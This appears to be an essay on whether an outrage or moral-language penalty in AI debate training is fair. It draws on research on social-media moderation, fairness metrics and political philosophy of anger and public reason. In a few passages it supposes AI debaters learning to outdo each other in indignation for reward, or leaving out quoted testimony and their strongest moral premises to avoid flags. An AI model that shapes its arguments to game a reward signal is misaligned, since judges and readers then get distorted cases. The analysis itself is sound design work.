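American conservatives have long complained that social media companies punish them more than liberals, and Twitter did suspend them more often after the 2020 presidential election. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a study in *Nature* that sampled 9,000 people from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, so the Trump group was suspended at about 4.4 times the rate.

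The researchers also examined which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, 20 each from mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news. The Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. A company that enforced a neutral rule against misinformation would therefore also have suspended more Trump supporters.

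Because fact-checkers may lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced group of 970 laypeople. The Trump group still shared four times as many low-quality links by those ratings. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the Trump group also shared far more such links when only Republicans' ratings counted. That is a strong answer to the concern about bias, since Republicans have no obvious motive to give low ratings to the sites their own side reads.

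It is harder to show that the links explain the suspensions, because nobody outside Twitter knows exactly why it suspended these accounts. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), the engineering professor David Broniatowski mentions that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Some of the Trump group may have lost their accounts then, whatever news they had shared. Mosleh and colleagues accept that they can't rule out bias, and claim only that unequal suspensions don't prove it.

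A site's trustworthiness is also only a rough guide to whether a particular post is true. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) instead uses Community Notes, a program in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to posts and other users vote on them. A note passes only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that passed between January 2023 and June 2024, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, although Democrats posted more overall. If this were because Democrats wrote more of the notes, the voting should have eliminated a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts, but those notes passed more often than notes on Democrats' posts (10.4% compared with 6.8%).

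However, voters can only reject bad notes; they can't add one that nobody wrote. If note writers looked harder at Republican posts, they would have caught a larger share of the misleading ones than of other misleading posts, even if every published note was fair.

A neutral rule against sharing toxic posts might have penalized liberals more than conservatives. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) found that liberals shared statements by members of Congress that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than the ones conservatives shared.

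### Equal flag rates or equal error rates

A designer who wants a fair detector could require it to flag the same share of passages in both styles, or to have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, a standard called equalized odds. Twitter's suspensions clearly don't meet the first standard, but they might meet the second.

An informative detector can't meet both standards if the base rates differ. Suppose an outrage detector scores 100 passages in each of two styles, and 40 are outraged in style A and 20 in style B. In both styles, the detector misses 10% of outraged passages and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones, so it flags more passages in style A. The last column shows what might happen if the designer raised the threshold for style A until the totals matched.

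| | Style A | Style B | Style A, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outraged passages flagged | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 | 24 of 40 |
| Calm passages flagged | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 | 2 of 60 |
| Total flags | 42 | 26 | 26 |
| Outraged passages missed | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Calm passages wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 86% | 69% | 92% |

With equal totals, a debater can use outrage without penalty four times as often in style A as in style B, and a calm passage is three times as likely to lose reward in style B as in style A.

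When error rates are equal, the gap in flag rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when FNR and FPR add up to 1. Such a detector flags calm and outraged passages at the same rate, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) makes a similar point about scores. If base rates differ and an informative score has the same average in both groups among those with the property, and likewise among those without it, then its overall average must differ between the groups. The paper is better known for a conflict between balanced errors and calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing in both groups. The last row of the table shows a version of this conflict, since error rates are equal but a flag is more likely to be correct in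 style A than in style B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the other classic paper on the problem, concerns tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a designer can often keep the scores calibrated and apply the equal-error requirement only to the decisions based on them. The paper demonstrates this with COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment tool. In AI debate, a judge could see calibrated scores while the penalty depended on flags with equal error rates. This doesn't resolve the conflict between equal error rates and equal flag rates, because both requirements apply to the flags.

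The designer therefore has to choose, and equal error rates are the better standard when both sides accept the labels and agree that the labeled behavior is a fault. Misinformation comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, since Republicans' own ratings produced the same pattern and few people defend spreading false news. Calling a fine unjust, or even being furious about it, is much less clearly a fault. If it isn't one, the penalty is undeserved even when the detector makes no mistakes.

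### The case against rules of calm speech

Lynn Sanders's "Against Deliberation" (1997) and Iris Marion Young's "Communication and the Other" (1996) criticize deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should settle political questions by exchanging reasons. Both start from the premise that such exchanges favor a particular style of speaking. In a passage quoted by Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies, Sanders describes deliberation as a request for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem", which implicitly excludes impassioned or extreme speech.

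The argument also assumes that speaking style is linked to social position. Young thought that women tend to speak more tentatively than men and express more emotion, as Hickerson and Gastil (2008) explain in *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*. The argument further assumes that listeners reward the favored style for the wrong reason. Young believed they do, because people mistake calm for objectivity, a claim quoted in Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*. If all of this is true, a rule of calm speech that applies to everyone still makes some people's arguments count for less, however good those arguments are.

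Hickerson and Gastil tested part of this by surveying more than 3,000 American jurors. They reasoned that if Sanders and Young were right, women, especially those of lower social status, should be less satisfied with jury deliberation than men. But gender and other demographic differences predicted satisfaction poorly, and emotion was an important part of the experience for both men and women.

The result weakens the claim that emotional speech comes mainly from women. It does less damage to the claim about influence, because a juror can be satisfied even if the other jurors ignored them. Sanders had cited jury research in which women, nonwhite jurors and poorer jurors spoke less often and seldom became foreman. The jurors surveyed also faced no penalty for sounding upset, so the survey can't show how they would have fared under one.

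Sanders also thought that prejudice could lead people to ignore some speakers no matter how good their reasons were or how skillfully they expressed them. Where that happens, dropping a rule about tone won't make people listen to those speakers.

### When anger is the right response

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) gives a different reason to object that doesn't depend on how groups tend to talk. Its main example is a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. Baldwin spoke of the forced labor and murder of Black Americans. Buckley did not deny the injustice, but replied that Black anger would do no good and that white Americans would meet it with violence.

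Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes things worse. But whether anger is useful is a separate question from whether it is apt. To be angry is to see something as a moral violation, and that judgment can be correct or mistaken. Anger is apt only if the violation is real, the angry person knows about it and is responding to it, and the anger is proportionate. If someone objects to a partner's infidelity and the partner replies that getting angry will only lead to more cheating, the reply may be accurate, but it doesn't address whether the anger is apt.

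Srinivasan thinks apt anger also has value of its own. She compares it to appreciating a beautiful thing, which is more than knowing that it is beautiful. Anger is also a way of calling on other people to recognize an injustice. So when apt anger would backfire, the victim has to give up either a fitting response or a chance of improving their situation. Srinivasan calls this forced choice affective injustice, and considers it a wrong in addition to the original one.

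For many people, because of how they grew up, a raised voice or a stinging phrase is part of being angry. Telling them to be angry without any of that amounts to telling them not to be angry, unless they first retrain themselves. Srinivasan rejects a defense of Buckley for this reason, and a defender of the penalty could say something similar, that it leaves people free to feel whatever they like and restricts only how they express it.

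She also objects that critics treat anger's bad results as a fact of nature, when those results depend largely on how other people choose to respond. An outrage penalty is an especially clear example, because the designer makes anger counterproductive by choosing a value for λ.

A designer would find it hard to penalize only anger that isn't apt. *Haters gonna hate* (2019), a blog post broadly sympathetic to Srinivasan, argues that people also get angry when they lose things they wrongly believe they are entitled to, so judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. In the debate about fining people for sleeping in the park, sparing apt anger would require first deciding whether the fine is unjust, which is what the debate is supposed to decide.

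### Sacred reasons in public debate

Religious thinkers have made a similar complaint about rules that restrict which reasons count. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens debating fundamental political questions should rely on public reasons, meaning reasons that others could reasonably accept whatever their religion or philosophy. He later allowed people to offer religious reasons at any time, as long as they eventually give sufficient public ones. Robert Audi similarly argued that people should not support a law that restricts others' conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it.

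Nicholas Wolterstorff, who debated Audi in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), objected that many believers think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their faith, so they can't simply set it aside when they enter a public meeting. A secular citizen who reasons from rights and welfare can say what they actually think, while a believer has to find substitute reasons. Wolterstorff also doubted that there is any body of secular principles that all reasonable people accept, in which case believers would give up their religious reasons without getting the promised common ground.

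The same argument can apply to nonreligious people. Someone may think that a war memorial deserves reverence, or that a town should keep a custom because earlier generations kept it, but be unable to restate that view as a claim about harm. A detector that treats "defiles" as moralizing and "harms" as ordinary description puts that person in the same position as a religious believer.

Audi's side can reasonably reply that believers may keep their religious reasons and need a secular one as well only when they want to coerce people who don't share their faith. Most believers would want the same protection from laws based on someone else's scripture. Rawls's requirement also covers secular philosophies, so a committed utilitarian can't justify a law just by saying that it maximizes happiness.

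A penalty on moral language wouldn't enforce either version of the principle. Audi and Rawls would accept "the fine punishes people for something they can't avoid" as a reason, but a detector might flag it anyway. Wolterstorff accepted that citizens should debate civilly, so he would have much less reason to object to a penalty for insults than to one for talk of sanctity.

Hickerson and Gastil cite the political theorist John Dryzek, who pointed out that even norms of mutual respect, such as reciprocity and recognition, may conflict with the values of religious fundamentalists.

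### The case for restraint

Martha Nussbaum rejects the claim that anger has value of its own. Roux (2025) explains in *Calm down, you'll make it worse* that Nussbaum considers anger morally objectionable and thinks it tends to make injustice worse. She makes an exception for a form she calls Transition-Anger, which is closer to compassionate hope and is directed at improving things. A designer who agreed with Nussbaum might penalize calls for revenge but not demands for change, although both can begin with the same accusation.

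Glen Pettigrove worries that anger distorts judgment. Srinivasan quotes his summary of psychological studies, which suggest that someone angry about work is more likely to kick the cat and more likely to believe that the cat deserves it. She replies that anger can reveal moral facts as well as obscure them, and that the balance is largely an empirical question. Pettigrove's concern is probably the strongest argument for a penalty in AI debate. If angry speeches make judges angry, and angry judges think less clearly, the penalty protects the verdict. Experiments with judges could test whether this happens without settling whether anger has value of its own.

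Levine questions whether demands for calm reasoning mainly serve the powerful. He takes Sanders's worries seriously, and found that many activists from the Global South shared them. But he points out that privileged people often feel no need to give reasons, and that ordinary people have a long tradition of demanding reasons from reluctant rulers. This is a good defense of requiring reasons, but a weaker defense of a rule about tone, because people who demand reasons from an autocrat are often angry.

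Other defenders of civility don't require calm. In *Mere Civility* (2017), the political theorist Teresa Bejan defends a minimal standard that lets people who despise each other's views go on arguing. This standard allows a lot of harsh moral criticism. It would support penalizing abuse that ends the conversation, but not every mention of injustice.

In "Moral Grandstanding" (2016), the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke object to grandstanding, which is contributing to a moral discussion largely to look morally impressive. Typical signs include piling on after others have made the point, inventing moral problems, displaying excessive emotion, and making ever stronger claims to outdo the last speaker. They argue that grandstanding makes people cynical about moral talk and pushes groups toward extremes. If they are right, penalizing showy moralizing could even protect moral argument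 by reserving words like "outrageous" for things that deserve them.

But grandstanding depends on motive, and a sincere person can write the same sentence as a show-off. Tosi and Warmke advise against publicly accusing individuals of it, partly because other people's motives are hard to know. A detector processes only the text, so it would penalize the sincere writer too. AI debaters presumably don't crave moral status, but two of them could still learn to outdo each other in expressing indignation if that won debates.

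### What an AI debater has to lose

Much of Srinivasan's argument doesn't apply to an AI debater. A designer assigns the debater its side, nobody has wronged it, and it may later have to argue the opposite side. If it writes an outraged passage because such passages have earned reward, the outrage isn't a response to an injustice, so by Srinivasan's conditions it isn't apt even if the fine is unjust. It would be cruel to tell Baldwin to retrain his emotions before speaking, but an AI debater's designer was going to retrain it anyway.

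The people a debater quotes are in a different position, because they are not in the debate and can't object. If a woman who sleeps in the park says that the fine disgusts her, her anger may well be apt. But as with testimony in AAE, a penalty gives the debater a reason not to quote her, and if the debater leaves her out, the judge never learns what she said.

Avoiding flags can also weaken the case for the position a debater defends, much as a client can be harmed when a lawyer leaves out the best argument, even though the lawyer may not mind. In a debate on assisted dying, for example, one side's main reason might be that human life is sacred. To avoid flags, the debater might argue instead that disabled patients could feel pressure to die. This is a serious argument, and Audi would welcome it, but unlike the original, it can be answered by saying that good safeguards could prevent the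 pressure. The debater could then lose on a question about safeguards, although the people whose position it was defending would oppose assisted dying even if the safeguards were perfect.

Those people may also read the debate, and if they find their main reason missing, they have grounds to distrust the verdict even if the detector was accurate. This matters more when a company uses the debates to decide how a public chatbot answers moral questions than in a laboratory test on chemistry questions, because the chatbot could give millions of people answers shaped by arguments that left out what they care about.

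### Questions of fact and questions of value

On a purely factual question, such as whether the fine reduced the number of people sleeping in the park, moral language such as calling the fine shameful gives the judge almost no information. A side that lost more reward for moralizing would have little reason to complain, because it could drop the moralizing without weakening its case. The unequal penalty would still be a problem if it changed who won, or if it discouraged evidence that sounds moral, such as testimony about suffering.

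On a question of value, moral premises are part of the answer. Consider the simplest argument against the fine:

1. People with no home can't avoid sleeping outside.
2. It is wrong to punish people for what they can't avoid.
3. So it is wrong to fine them for sleeping in the park.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the fact alone. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. A moral-language penalty would encourage debaters to do the same. The debater could state the fact about homelessness without being penalized, leave out the principle about punishment, and hope the judge supplied it.

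Whether the judge fills in an unstated principle depends on the judge's own values. Most judges would probably fill in the principle about punishment without noticing. The other debater might say that the camp is on a war memorial, and rely on the principle that people should not treat a memorial like any other piece of ground. A judge who doesn't already accept that principle needs someone to explain it, and explaining it takes moral language. So a penalty can favor one side even if the detector flags both sides' premises equally often and makes no mistakes, because the side whose values the judge already shares can leave them unstated. Neither fairness standard nor a swap test would reveal this problem, because it comes from the judge's values rather than the detector's flags.

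A designer could reduce the problem by letting each debater state its moral premises once without a penalty, and penalizing only repetition or abuse after that. Both sides would then have to say openly which principles they rely on, and their opponents could attack them. The allowance would need to be long enough to explain an unfamiliar principle, since "suffering is bad" takes three words and explaining why a place can be sacred may take a paragraph.

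Many disputes can't be divided into facts and values, though. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "exploit" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. A debater who writes "the guards were cruel" is saying something about what the guards did and also condemning it. If the debater wrote "the guards caused pain" instead to avoid a flag, the condemnation would be lost, and so would part of the description, since dentists also cause pain without being cruel.
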